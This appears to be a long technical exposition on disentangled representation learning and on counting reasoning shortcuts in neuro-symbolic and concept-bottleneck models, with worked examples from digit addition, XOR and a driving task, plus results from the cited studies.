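Six methods, each at six strengths, were trained with 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets, giving 12,600 models. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. The images showed simple shapes, cars and toys. Three of the data sets were variations on one called dSprites, with random colours, a noisy background, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes.

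Locatello and colleagues then used regression to measure how well the training choices predicted the scores. On average, the objective (which of the six methods they used) explained 37% of the variance. The objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the remaining 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor strength often scored higher than a run with a bad seed and a good strength.

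The results behind these averages vary widely. The objective explained 1% of the variance in BetaVAE scores on Cars3D and 89% on the *Scream* images. The averages also depend on which strengths the team tried, and a wider range would probably have given strength a larger share. The paper concludes that seeds and strengths matter more than the objective. This is true of the two combined, but the seed's share alone is 41%, only slightly more than the objective's 37%.

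For someone building a model, it matters more whether a good choice carries over to other data sets and metrics. In each of 10,000 trials, the researchers used labels to find the best objective and strength for one seed, one data set and one metric. They then trained with that choice under another seed and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The informed choice won or tied 80.7% of the time on the same data set and metric, 59.3% on a different data set, and 54.9% when the metric changed as well. Chance would give about 50%. The 2020 version added photographs of a robotic arm and found similar rates of 81.9%, 59.6% and 52.7%.

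So even with labels for the right data, a model trained with a good setting did worse than a random model about one time in five. Picking individual runs without labels worked no better. Neither the reconstruction error, the divergence term, the sum of the two nor the total correlation tracked disentanglement consistently across data sets.

The study has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The images were mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values were all equally common. Every model used the same convolutional architecture and ten latent coordinates. The team fixed the six strengths per method in advance, so some methods might have done better with other settings. The percentages describe the leading methods of 2019 on toy images, so they can't be read as error rates for current systems.

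### Why some runs line up with the factors

With Gaussian latent variables, the loss is in theory the same for a representation and any rotation of it, so the good runs still need explaining. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the representation's alignment with the coordinate axes to a computational convenience. Programmers usually give each latent coordinate independent noise, which makes the loss depend on how the representation is rotated.

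Their example is a decoder that turns two coordinates $a$ and $b$ into three pixel values, $4a+b$, $-3a+b$ and $5a-b$. Noise in $a$ adds $(16+9+25)\sigma_a^2 = 50\sigma_a^2$ to the expected squared error, and noise in $b$ adds only $3\sigma_b^2$. The penalty on precision in effect fixes the product of the two variances. If that product is 1, the smallest possible added error is $2\sqrt{50\times3}\approx24.5$, which the network reaches by storing $a$ precisely and $b$ coarsely.

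If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match, the pictures without noise stay exactly the same. But the two coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error more than doubles to $2\sqrt{30.5\times22.5}\approx52.4$, because both coordinates now matter too much to store coarsely. The best rotation has an error of about 23.1 and makes the two coordinates change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

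Rolínek and colleagues proved that this part of the loss favours perpendicular effects, at least when the network either stores each coordinate precisely or ignores it. When they let the noise in different coordinates be correlated, the average disentanglement score of a β-VAE on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder without noise.

This bias on the model helps only if the true factors also change the pixels in roughly perpendicular directions and by different amounts, since rotating two perpendicular effects of equal size does not increase the training loss. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) tested how much the results depend on that property of the data. A network was trained to make small changes to the images that left the factors intact but made an entangled representation easier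 to decode. On Shapes3D, a data set of simple rendered scenes, the β-VAE's average MIG dropped from 0.60 to 0.09. Random noise of the same maximum size did no harm (0.66). The score also did not drop for a method that relies on the order of images in time and is not a variational autoencoder (0.44 before the changes, 0.47 after).

The successes therefore came largely from a match between the method and the benchmark images. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the same structure. Street scenes give some reason for doubt, because a traffic light fills few pixels and the network encodes most precisely whatever changes the picture most. In the 2019 study, reconstructions of the *Scream* images similarly lost the shapes altogether. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) develops an explicit theory of when perpendicular effects make factors identifiable from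 unlabelled data.

### Choosing a model without labels since 2019

The same explanation led to a label-free score that works better than the ones in the 2019 study. If the bias pulls successful runs towards one alignment, those runs should resemble each other, while failed runs can each mix the factors differently. Duan and colleagues therefore rank models by how well they agree across random seeds. They train several models with the same settings but different seeds, compare every coordinate of one with every coordinate of another, and look for one-to-one matches.

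The score for each coordinate that carries information is the square of its strongest similarity to a coordinate in the other model, divided by the sum of all its similarities. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.81, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The score for a pair of models is the average of these scores, and a model's final score is the median over its pairs. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't lower the score.

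In a test on 5,400 models, this ranking did about as well as the label-based metrics at choosing settings and models. This result qualifies the conclusion that good runs can't be found without labels. But agreement between models trained from different seeds is evidence that a solution is repeatable, and a repeatable solution is correct only if the data favour the true factors. On images like those Zietlow and colleagues altered, the models could agree on a wrong mixture of factors and still score well.

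Recent papers have not settled how to choose models without labels. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses agreement between seeds to choose its settings, but still calls label-free selection "notoriously difficult". *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) describes such selection as an open problem and tunes most of its models with the true factors. This shows what each architecture can achieve, but someone without labels could not repeat the tuning. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from the seed with the lowest reconstruction error out of ten, and calls this a best-case protocol.

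*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) found that, across 25 runs of a diffusion-based method, disentanglement early in training correlated with the final score. Abandoning bad runs early could therefore save computing time, but anyone using a label-based metric for the early check would still need the true factors.

Seeds also complicate the search for concepts inside large language models. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four similar variants with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction rather than the quality of the features. On nine others, the top-scoring variant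 was different for each seed.

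## Counting the wrong concept assignments that known rules allow

Known rules and task labels rule out many wrong concept assignments, but often not all of them. A predictor fits its training data perfectly whenever applying the rules to its predicted concepts gives the right labels. If several combinations of concepts lead to the same label, a model can output the wrong combination and still fit the labels, however many labelled images it has trained on. The number of wrong assignments that remain depends on the task, and for small tasks an engineer can calculate it before training.

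### Why more data may not help

Let $f^*$ be the function that takes each image to its true combination of concepts, and let $\beta$ be the function by which the rule takes each combination to a label. A predictor with extractor $f$ outputs the label $\beta(f(x))$. As Marconato and colleagues (2026) show, it reaches the highest possible likelihood exactly when

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(f^*(x))$$

for almost every image $x$ that can occur in training. Suppose two combinations, $a$ and $b$, have the same label. Take the true extractor $f^*$ and change it so that it outputs $b$ wherever it used to output $a$. Every label stays correct, so the altered extractor fits an infinite data set as well as the true one does.

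This construction is impossible only if every combination has its own label. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule $y = 2c_1 + c_2$ gives the four combinations four different labels, so a model that gets every label right also gets every concept right. The rule "at least one of the two is true" gives three combinations the same label, so a model can predict any of the three in place of another and still get the label right. The driving task has eight combinations and only two labels, so some combinations must share a label.

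The argument assumes that the network can learn any function from images to concepts. A more restricted network may be unable to learn $b$ in place of $a$, in which case the labels can be enough.

### Concept remappings and the counting formula

Infinitely many extractors may fit the labels, because they can also differ in how they treat individual images. Marconato and colleagues (2023) therefore count concept remappings. A remapping $\alpha$ takes each true combination $g$ to the combination $\alpha(g)$ that the model reports. For the intended extractor, $\alpha(g) = g$. The number of reasoning shortcuts is

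$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\} \; - \; 1.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains every remapping that the network can learn, and the support contains every combination that occurs in training. The bracketed term is 1 if the remapping gives the right label for all of these combinations and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the intended solution from the count.

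The formula assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that each combination of concepts has exactly one label. The first assumption fails when a parked truck hides a pedestrian. The formula also counts only deterministic remappings, in which the model reports the same combination for all images with the same true concepts. It therefore leaves out an extractor that mistakes red lights for pedestrians only in the rain, even though that extractor would also fit the driving labels.

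The sum has a simple closed form if every combination occurs in training and the network can learn any remapping. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive it in a few lines. Let $S_y$ be the set of combinations with label $y$. A fitting remapping can send each member of $S_y$ to any member of $S_y$, which gives $|S_y|$ choices for each of $|S_y|$ combinations. The number of fitting remappings, including the intended one, is therefore

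$$\prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|}.$$

### Two bits and a traffic light

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A remapping can send each of the four combinations of bits to any of the four, so there are $4^4 = 256$ remappings. The combinations 00 and 11 have the label 0, and 01 and 10 have the label 1. By the formula, $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ remappings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

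One shortcut flips both bits. Another maps 00 and 11 to 00, and 01 and 10 to 01, so the first predicted bit is always 0 and the second always equals the label. A network with this shortcut has learned to predict the label directly and outputs it in place of the second concept.

If the network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to flip both bits. The true label changes whenever one bit changes, so a reader that always outputs the same value would get some labels wrong. Each reader must therefore either preserve its bit or flip it, and flipping only one bit would reverse every label.

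With three bits, $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ remappings fit the XOR rule when the network reads all the bits together. If the same network reads each bit separately, there are no shortcuts, because flipping all three bits reverses their XOR. Using a different network for each bit allows three shortcuts, one for each pair of bits, because flipping two bits leaves the XOR unchanged.

In the driving task, one combination leads to "go" and seven lead to "stop". With all eight in the training data, $1^1 \times 7^7 = 823{,}543$ remappings fit, about one in twenty of the $8^8$ possible. All but the correct one are shortcuts, which leaves 823,542. They include the extractor that merged pedestrians with red lights and the five disentangled extractors that attached names to the wrong things but always gave the right action. One of those five only swaps red lights and pedestrians. The other four assign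 the names in other ways and reverse the meaning of two outputs, so their output for the "go" scene is still correct.

All of these shortcuts are correct when the light is green and the road is empty, because only that combination leads to "go". So if a model fits perfectly and the training data are complete, an engineer can trust its reported concepts whenever the car goes, but they may be wrong in every scene where it stops.

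Incomplete data make this worse. If no training image shows a green light with a pedestrian, the model can assign any of the eight combinations to that scene, including the one that makes the car go. The number of shortcuts rises to $7^6 \times 8 - 1 = 941{,}191$, and one in eight of the remappings that fit the training data would make the car drive at the pedestrian.

Real driving data have far more concepts. The BDD-OIA data set labels street scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and the permitted actions. For just the actions of moving forward and stopping, Marconato and colleagues (2023) count $7^7 \times 280^{280}$ fitting remappings, a number with 692 digits.

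### What controls the count

Digit addition is a standard test for neuro-symbolic predictors. The input is two images of handwritten digits, usually from MNIST, and the label is the sum of the digits. Marconato and colleagues (2026) illustrate shortcuts with a version whose only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The counts below are original calculations for variants of this task, under the assumption that the same network reads each image separately. They cover only the four digits that occur in training.

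The network assigns the value $\alpha(4)$ to images of a 4. The first example requires $\alpha(4) + \alpha(5) = 9$, which ten pairs of digits satisfy. The second requires $\alpha(3) + \alpha(2) = 5$, which six pairs satisfy. So 60 assignments fit both examples, and the 59 incorrect ones are shortcuts. For instance, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

| Training signal | Fitting assignments | Shortcuts |
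|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 | 59 |
| The same, plus 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 | 5 |
| The same, plus 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 | 5 |
| The same, plus both extra sums | 1 | 0 |
| Original sums, different digits must get different values | 36 | 35 |
| Original sums, plus whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
| Original sums, plus products | 4 | 3 |
| Original sums, plus products and the comparison | 1 | 0 |

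The extra sums rule out the wrong assignments because they repeat digits. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 implies $\alpha(5) = 5$, and the original examples then give $\alpha(4) = 4$. Adding the example 5 + 3 = 8 determines the other two digits.

With products as a second label, three shortcuts are left. Marconato and colleagues (2026) state that the sum and the product together leave only the intended assignment, but this is a mistake. Two numbers with sum 9 and product 20 are the solutions of

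$$t^2 - 9t + 20 = 0,$$

which are 4 and 5. Nothing in the equation determines which image is which, because addition and multiplication both ignore order. The network can read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, and it can swap 2 and 3 in the same way, with or without the first swap. The comparison label removes all three shortcuts because it does depend on order.

Sums and products together can be enough to identify the digits when the examples share digits. An experiment in the 2023 paper labelled the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3) with both their sum and their product, and only the correct values satisfy all six equations.

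The design of the network matters just as much. A single network that reads both digits at once can label a 5 differently depending on the other digit, so it can replace each pair with any pair that has the same sum. For the four sums that left no shortcuts above, there are 10, 6, 9 and 9 such pairs, so 4,860 remappings fit. With all 100 pairs of digits in training, the closed formula gives about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ fitting remappings for this network. If the same network instead reads each digit separately, there are no shortcuts, because the training pairs include each digit added to itself.

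Marconato and colleagues (2023) identify the same four influences in their formula: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the remappings that the network's architecture can express. Requiring different digits to get different values is an example of changing the objective, since a network that also had to redraw its input would do so less accurately if it merged two digits.

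### How often training ends in a shortcut

The count does not give the probability that a model will learn a shortcut. To find out how often shortcuts occur in practice, Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained predictors of three designs, DeepProbLog (a probabilistic predictor), the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, until they had 30 near-perfect models of each. They used two tasks, three-bit XOR and digit addition, with every combination in the training data.

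When the network read the whole input together, every XOR model learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models learned one, as did 82.9% of those trained with the semantic loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. None of the models learned a shortcut on either task when the network read each bit or digit separately.

If training were equally likely to produce any of the $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ fitting remappings, models would almost never learn the right digits. About 17% of the semantic-loss models did, so training favours some solutions, although not necessarily the correct ones.

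Another experiment in the paper shows the opposite. Its training examples were 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4, with only the sums as labels and one network reading each digit. These examples allow only one shortcut, which gets every digit wrong by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. If training were equally likely to arrive at the shortcut or the correct values, it would find the correct values half the time. But over ten runs, the semantic-loss models averaged an F1 score of 99.5% on the labels and 0.0% on the concepts. (The F1 score combines how many of a model's detections are correct with how many true cases it finds.) A small number of shortcuts is therefore reassuring only if that number is zero.

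### What a count of zero guarantees

Counting deterministic remappings is also informative for probabilistic predictors, which can spread their probability over several remappings. Marconato and colleagues (2023) prove that, under the assumptions of the formula, every perfect fit is a mixture of deterministic remappings that fit. The intended remapping is therefore the only perfect fit if no other deterministic remapping fits. If two or more fit, they can be mixed in infinitely many ways, although a network that predicts each concept independently cannot represent all of these mixtures.

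Unlike probabilistic logic, fuzzy logic can penalize a mixture of concept assignments even when each one satisfies the rule. For example, a model might give probability 0.5 to $c_1$ alone and 0.5 to $c_2$ alone when the rule is "$c_1$ or $c_2$". A probabilistic predictor gives the rule probability 1 because both assignments satisfy it. The default operator in Logic Tensor Networks computes $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so the mixture is not a perfect fit.

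Bortolotti and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2025 to any inference layer with a property they call extremality, as Marconato and colleagues (2026) report. An inference layer has this property if, whenever two combinations lead to different labels, it is less certain about the label for a mixture of them than about the more certain of their two labels. With such a layer and a count of zero, every model that reaches the highest possible likelihood has the correct concepts. The guarantee covers only perfect fits on unlimited data, so it does not bound the concept errors of a model that gets 98% of its labels right.

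### Measuring the risk instead

Yang and colleagues (2024) approached the problem through statistical learning theory, which studies how a model's expected error depends on its training. Marconato and colleagues (2026) restate their main result. It uses a quantity called knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out:

$$\mathrm{KC} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,\text{number of combinations } c \text{ that are inconsistent with } y\,\big].$$

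In the driving task, "go" rules out seven of the eight combinations and "stop" rules out only one. If half of the images carry each label, the knowledge complexity is $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 1 = 4$. The maximum is 7, reached only when every label in the data leaves exactly one possible combination. According to the theorem, if the complexity is below the maximum, some extractor has a label risk of zero and an arbitrarily large concept risk.

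Suppose that the true scene is a red light and an empty road. An extractor gives this combination a probability of 0.001 and the remaining 0.999 to a pedestrian with no lights. Both combinations mean "stop", so the predicted label is certain and correct. The concept risk is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true combination, so this scene contributes $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$. Lowering $p$ to one in a million raises the contribution to 13.8, and the contribution has no upper limit.

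"Unbounded" therefore refers to the logarithmic penalty for confident mistakes, not to the proportion of wrong concepts, which cannot exceed 100%. The theorem proves only that a bad extractor exists, but the experiments above show that training produces such extractors.

Knowledge complexity is an imperfect measure of how safe a task is, because it depends on how common each label is. If 90% of the driving images are labelled "go", the complexity rises from 4 to 6.4, but the same 823,542 shortcuts still fit. A data set with only "go" images would reach the maximum of 7, and a model trained on it would learn nothing about pedestrians.

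Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that a small label error can guarantee a small concept error in tasks where one network reads every part of the input. Their condition, as the 2026 survey describes it, is that inputs repeating a single concept value must have a different label for each value. Addition meets this condition because every double has a different sum, from 0 + 0 = 0 to 9 + 9 = 18, but XOR fails it because 00 and 11 have the same label. Even when the condition holds, the bound is loose. For two digits, the concept error can be of the order of the square root of the label error, so a label error of 1% could go with a concept error of about 10%.

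The condition on the rule is not enough if the data are incomplete. Addition satisfies the condition, but the training set with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 contains no doubles and leaves 59 shortcuts.

### Checking a task by computer

Remappings can be counted by hand for four digits but not for most tasks. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts, there are $2^k$ combinations and $(2^k)^{2^k}$ remappings, or about 17 million remappings for three concepts and $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ for five. Researchers therefore use programs that solve logical puzzles.

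These programs treat the task as a constraint satisfaction problem, where the goal is to find values that meet a list of conditions. In the setup of He and Li (2025), *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, the extractor sorts the inputs into groups, for example one for each digit. Each group is a variable, its possible values are the concept values, and each labelled example is a constraint. The small addition task has four variables, two constraints and 60 solutions.

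He and Li proved that the task is learnable exactly when there is one solution. If there are several, the concept error that remains even with unlimited data depends on how much they disagree. This disagreement can differ even when the number of shortcuts is the same. In the table above, adding either 5 + 5 = 10 or 5 + 3 = 8 leaves five shortcuts. With the first, all solutions agree on 4 and 5 and disagree only about 2 and 3, while with the second they disagree about all four digits.

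This approach assumes the images are already sorted into groups. That is reasonable for clear images of single digits, but in street scenes, sorting the images by whether they contain a pedestrian is a large part of the problem.

**countrss** estimates how many remappings fit the rules and training combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues released it in 2024 as part of rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues (2026) explain how it works. The tool represents each remapping as a grid of zeros and ones that shows which learned value goes with which true value. It then writes the rules and training combinations as a logical formula about the grid, so that each solution of the formula is one fitting remapping. Finally, it passes the formula to an existing program that estimates the number of solutions. With high probability, the estimate is close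 to the true count.

The tool assumes that the network processes the parts of the input separately, because otherwise the formula would have far too many variables for current solvers. Its estimate does not apply to a network that processes the whole image at once, and the addition example shows how large the difference can be. Someone also has to list the concept combinations in the training data, which may be unknown if nobody has annotated them.

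Often the exact number of wrong assignments matters less than whether there are any. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) search for any solution other than the intended one, using answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to listing all solutions of a set of constraints. If a complete search finds none, the intended assignment is the only solution among the kind of assignments searched.

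A quick test for shortcuts is to swap each pair of concept values. If a swap preserves all the labels, the task has a shortcut, but a task can have a shortcut even if no swap does. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three groups of images and the values 0, 1 and 2, where each group's value must be one more than the previous group's and 0 follows 2. The intended assignment is (0, 1, 2). No swap of two values satisfies the constraints, but the rotations (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both do.

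The computer search by Takemura and colleagues provides a check on an earlier count for the MNIST-EvenOdd task. Marconato and colleagues (2023) found seven fitting assignments for the even digits and seven for the odd, or 49 in total, but there are six of each, or 36 in total. The task trains on eight sums, four between even digits and four between odd ones. The even sums are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. If the network reads 6 as $t$, it must read 0 as $6-t$, 4 as $10-t$, 8 as $t+2$ and 2 as $8-t$ to get these sums right. All five values are digits only when $t$ is between 1 and 6, so six assignments fit. The odd digits work the same way. One of the 36 assignments is the correct one, which leaves 35 shortcuts, the same number that the search found.

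Only one of those 35 gives every digit a different value. It adds 5 to each digit and drops the tens, so 0 becomes 5 and 6 becomes 1. The sum 0 + 6 then becomes 5 + 1, which is still 6, so the label does not change. The same is true of the other seven sums.

The main version of the check looks only for one-to-one assignments like this one, so it can report no shortcuts when some exist. The MNIST-Half task uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The one-to-one search finds no shortcuts here, but a network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The unrestricted search finds this shortcut and one more. This example, which comes from the paper itself, contradicts the paper's claim that the restriction loses no generality when the question is whether any shortcut exists. Users of the program should run the unrestricted search, because nothing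 in ordinary training stops a network from merging two concepts.

On eight benchmark tasks, each search took about half a second or less. The researchers stopped each search at 10,000 solutions, and four tasks, including both driving tasks, reached that limit in the unrestricted search. For those four, they used only two to eight artificial examples instead of the full training data. Adding examples can only remove solutions, so if the artificial examples had left no shortcuts, the full data would leave none either. But the full data may leave few shortcuts even when the artificial examples leave many.

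Takemura and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. No known method solves every problem in either class quickly. The short running times are encouraging for small tasks, but the program could still take too long on a larger one.

### Symmetries of the images and symmetries of the rules

The shift by five resembles the scrambling function $f$ in the impossibility theorem that Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019. That function changes the factors but not their distribution, so the images stay the same. Similarly, a shortcut $\alpha$ changes the concepts but not the label, so $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$. Both are symmetries, meaning that they change the hidden variables without affecting the training signal, so no amount of data can reveal them.

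The theorem's alternatives exist for any process that turns the factors into images, but the symmetries of a rule depend on the task. A different rule or a few more examples can remove all of these symmetries, as the two extra sums did, and a program can sometimes confirm that none remain.

Shortcuts can also destroy information, which the scrambling function never does because it is invertible. In the driving task, only $7! = 5{,}040$ of the 823,543 fitting remappings keep all eight scenes distinct, and the other 99.4% merge at least two. Testing whether the scene can be reconstructed from the concepts would detect these merges, but it would miss a remapping that only swaps red lights and pedestrians.

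Labels and images can each rule out wrong concept assignments that the other allows. In the earlier example with the discs, a single label was enough to rule out one scrambled description. If the eight scenes had different, known frequencies, those frequencies could rule out remappings that fit every driving label, as in the earlier example with two bits.

All these counts are for a fixed rule $\beta$. If the model also learns its rule, it can combine any remapping that keeps the scenes distinct with a rule that undoes the remapping, and still predict every label correctly.

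## What changes when the rules are learned too

Many models learn their rules from the same task labels as their concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, a network predicts a set of concepts, and a simple layer, usually a weighted sum, learns to derive the label from them. Nobody has to write the rule in advance, but a mistake in the concepts can now cancel a mistake in the rule. The model can then fit the labels perfectly even though its concepts, its rules or both are wrong, which *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls a joint reasoning shortcut.

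### Three solutions to a parity task

The main example uses two images of handwritten digits, and the task is to predict whether the sum of the digits is odd. The training data contains even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs.

The intended model reads both digits, adds them and checks whether the sum is odd. A model with the wrong concepts but the right rule maps every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, then applies the same rule. A model with the wrong concepts and the wrong rule uses the same mapping but subtracts the second value from the first instead of adding them.

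| Digits | Correct label | Intended model | Wrong concepts, right rule | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 0 (even) | 4 + 2 = 6, so 0 | 0 + 0 = 0, so 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0 (even) | 7 + 3 = 10, so 0 | 1 + 1 = 2, so 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 7, 2 | 1 (odd) | 7 + 2 = 9, so 1 | 1 + 0 = 1, so 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2, 7 (not in training) | 1 (odd) | 2 + 7 = 9, so 1 | 0 + 1 = 1, so 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, but the subtracting model fails on the unseen pair.

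A model can also read every digit correctly and still learn a wrong rule. The training data leave out 25 of the 100 ordered pairs. If the model stores its rule as a table, it can give either label to each missing pair. This means $2^{25}$ tables (about 34 million) fit the data, and only one of them is right.

### What counts as a correct solution

When the model learns its own rules, the order of its concepts and the codes for their values are arbitrary. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any solution in which the concepts are right up to reordering and relabelling, and the rule changes to match. They say that such a model has the intended semantics. If $\alpha$ is the concept remapping, $\beta$ the learned rule and $\beta^*$ the true one, there must be a reordering $P$ and an invertible relabelling $\psi$ of each concept's values such that

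$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P(g)), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*(P^{-1}(\psi^{-1}(c))).$$

The learned rule undoes the relabelling and reordering, then applies the true rule. In the driving task, all 48 disentangled extractors are correct under this definition, including the one that swaps red lights and pedestrians. Only one of them was correct when the rule was written in advance.

The counting formula now runs over pairs of a remapping and a rule:

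$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\} \; - \; C.$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs with the intended semantics, which is 48 for the driving task. The driving total below is an original calculation. If the learned rule assigns "go" to $k$ of the eight combinations, the extractor can send the one true "go" scene to any of those $k$, and each of the seven "stop" scenes to any of the other $8-k$. The number of fitting pairs is

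$$\sum_{k=1}^{7} \binom{8}{k}\, k\,(8-k)^7 = 40{,}611{,}200.$$

Subtracting 48 leaves 40,611,152 joint shortcuts, about 49 times as many as with the fixed rule.

More informative labels would remove many of these, but not all. Even if every scene had its own label, the rule could undo any of the $8! = 40{,}320$ ways of shuffling the eight scenes. So with two or more concepts, task labels alone can never bring the count to zero if one network processes the whole scene and the rule can be any table.

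Restricting the extractor can eliminate joint shortcuts. Suppose one network reads each digit separately, the label is the sum of two digits, and training includes every pair. If the network assigned two digits the same value, no rule could produce the different sums they make with a third digit. The network must therefore assign each of the ten digits a different value, which determines every entry of the rule table and leaves no joint shortcuts.

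The parity label is much weaker, because it only forces the network to keep even digits apart from odd ones. With just the digits 0, 1 and 2, the network can merge 0 and 2 in six ways. It then uses only two of its three values, so five of the nine entries in the rule table are never used and can hold either parity. That gives $6 \times 2^5 = 192$ joint shortcuts, or 384 if the two digits may also trade places, the number Bortolotti and colleagues report. When the rule is fixed, there are 11 shortcuts.

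For eight digit values, they estimate 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and $5.4 \times 10^{20}$ joint ones. Most of the difference comes from unused table entries. If rules that differ only in those entries count as the same, about 4.2 million joint shortcuts remain. The unused entries don't affect the model's own predictions, but they matter to anyone who corrects a concept by hand or reuses the rule with a better extractor.

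### When the deterministic count is enough

The count leaves out extractors that spread their probability over several combinations. As with fixed rules, it is still enough if the inference layer is extremal, meaning that splitting probability between two combinations with different labels makes its prediction less certain. For example, a probabilistic predictor for addition that splits its probability evenly between (0, 1) and (0, 2) gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, whereas either combination alone would give its sum a probability of 1.

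Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if the layer is extremal and no deterministic joint shortcuts exist, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the intended semantics. The true concepts determine the label, so a perfect fit must give the correct label a probability of 1 on every training example. A model that mixes a correct remapping with one that gets some scene wrong puts weight on two different labels for that scene, and extremality then keeps the correct label's probability below 1.

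The proof does not cover the case where two correct remappings share the same rule. Suppose a designer restricts the driving network to the 48 disentangled extractors and their mixtures, so that the deterministic count is zero. The car's rule gives the same output for red lights and pedestrians. So an extractor that outputs "50% red light, 50% pedestrian" for every red light and every pedestrian predicts "stop" with certainty and fits perfectly, but it doesn't have the intended semantics. The theorem also needs the condition that no reordering or relabelling leaves the rule unchanged.

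Probabilistic logic layers are extremal, but the usual layer of a concept bottleneck model may not be. It scores each label and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentially magnifies gaps between scores. Suppose combination A gives three labels the scores 5, −95 and 4, and combination B gives them −95, 5 and 4. Each combination alone makes its best label about 73% likely. An even mixture has scores of −45, −45 and 4, so the third label becomes almost certain, although it is not the most likely label under either combination. In a trained bottleneck model for addition, Bortolotti and colleagues found that 95% of the relevant pairs of combinations met the extremality condition, and the rest missed it by at most 0.0014.

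### What trained models learn

The experiments compared addition, which has no joint shortcuts when a network reads the digits separately, with parity, which has many. Both tasks used all pairs of digits. Only DeepProbLog received the rules. Deep Symbolic Learning learns a rule table along with the concepts. The experiments also included a probabilistic version of it and an ensemble of extractors that share one learned table. The self-explaining network can use a different rule for each image and must also reconstruct its input. No model received concept labels. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs, after matching the learned digit values to the true ones.

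| Model | Addition: concepts | Addition: rules | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules given) | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Probabilistic version | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
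| Self-explaining network | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The paper reports averages rather than how many runs ended in a shortcut, but the averages for Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic version indicate that both in effect learned the parity shortcut every time. A network that outputs one value for all even digits and another for all odd digits would score 0.067 on concepts and leave eight of its ten values unused. Both models scored 0.07 and left 80% of the values unused, with almost no variation between runs.

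The rule scores are about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give, partly because the researchers tested the rules on all ten true digits when the rules had only ever received two values. A learned rule they show for the bottleneck model is correct on those two values.

Addition was also less safe than the table suggests. The bottleneck model was trained with a small entropy term, which encourages a network to use all its concept values. Without it, the model still scored 0.98 on labels but only 0.74 on concepts and 0.37 on rules. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only perfect fits with an extremal layer.

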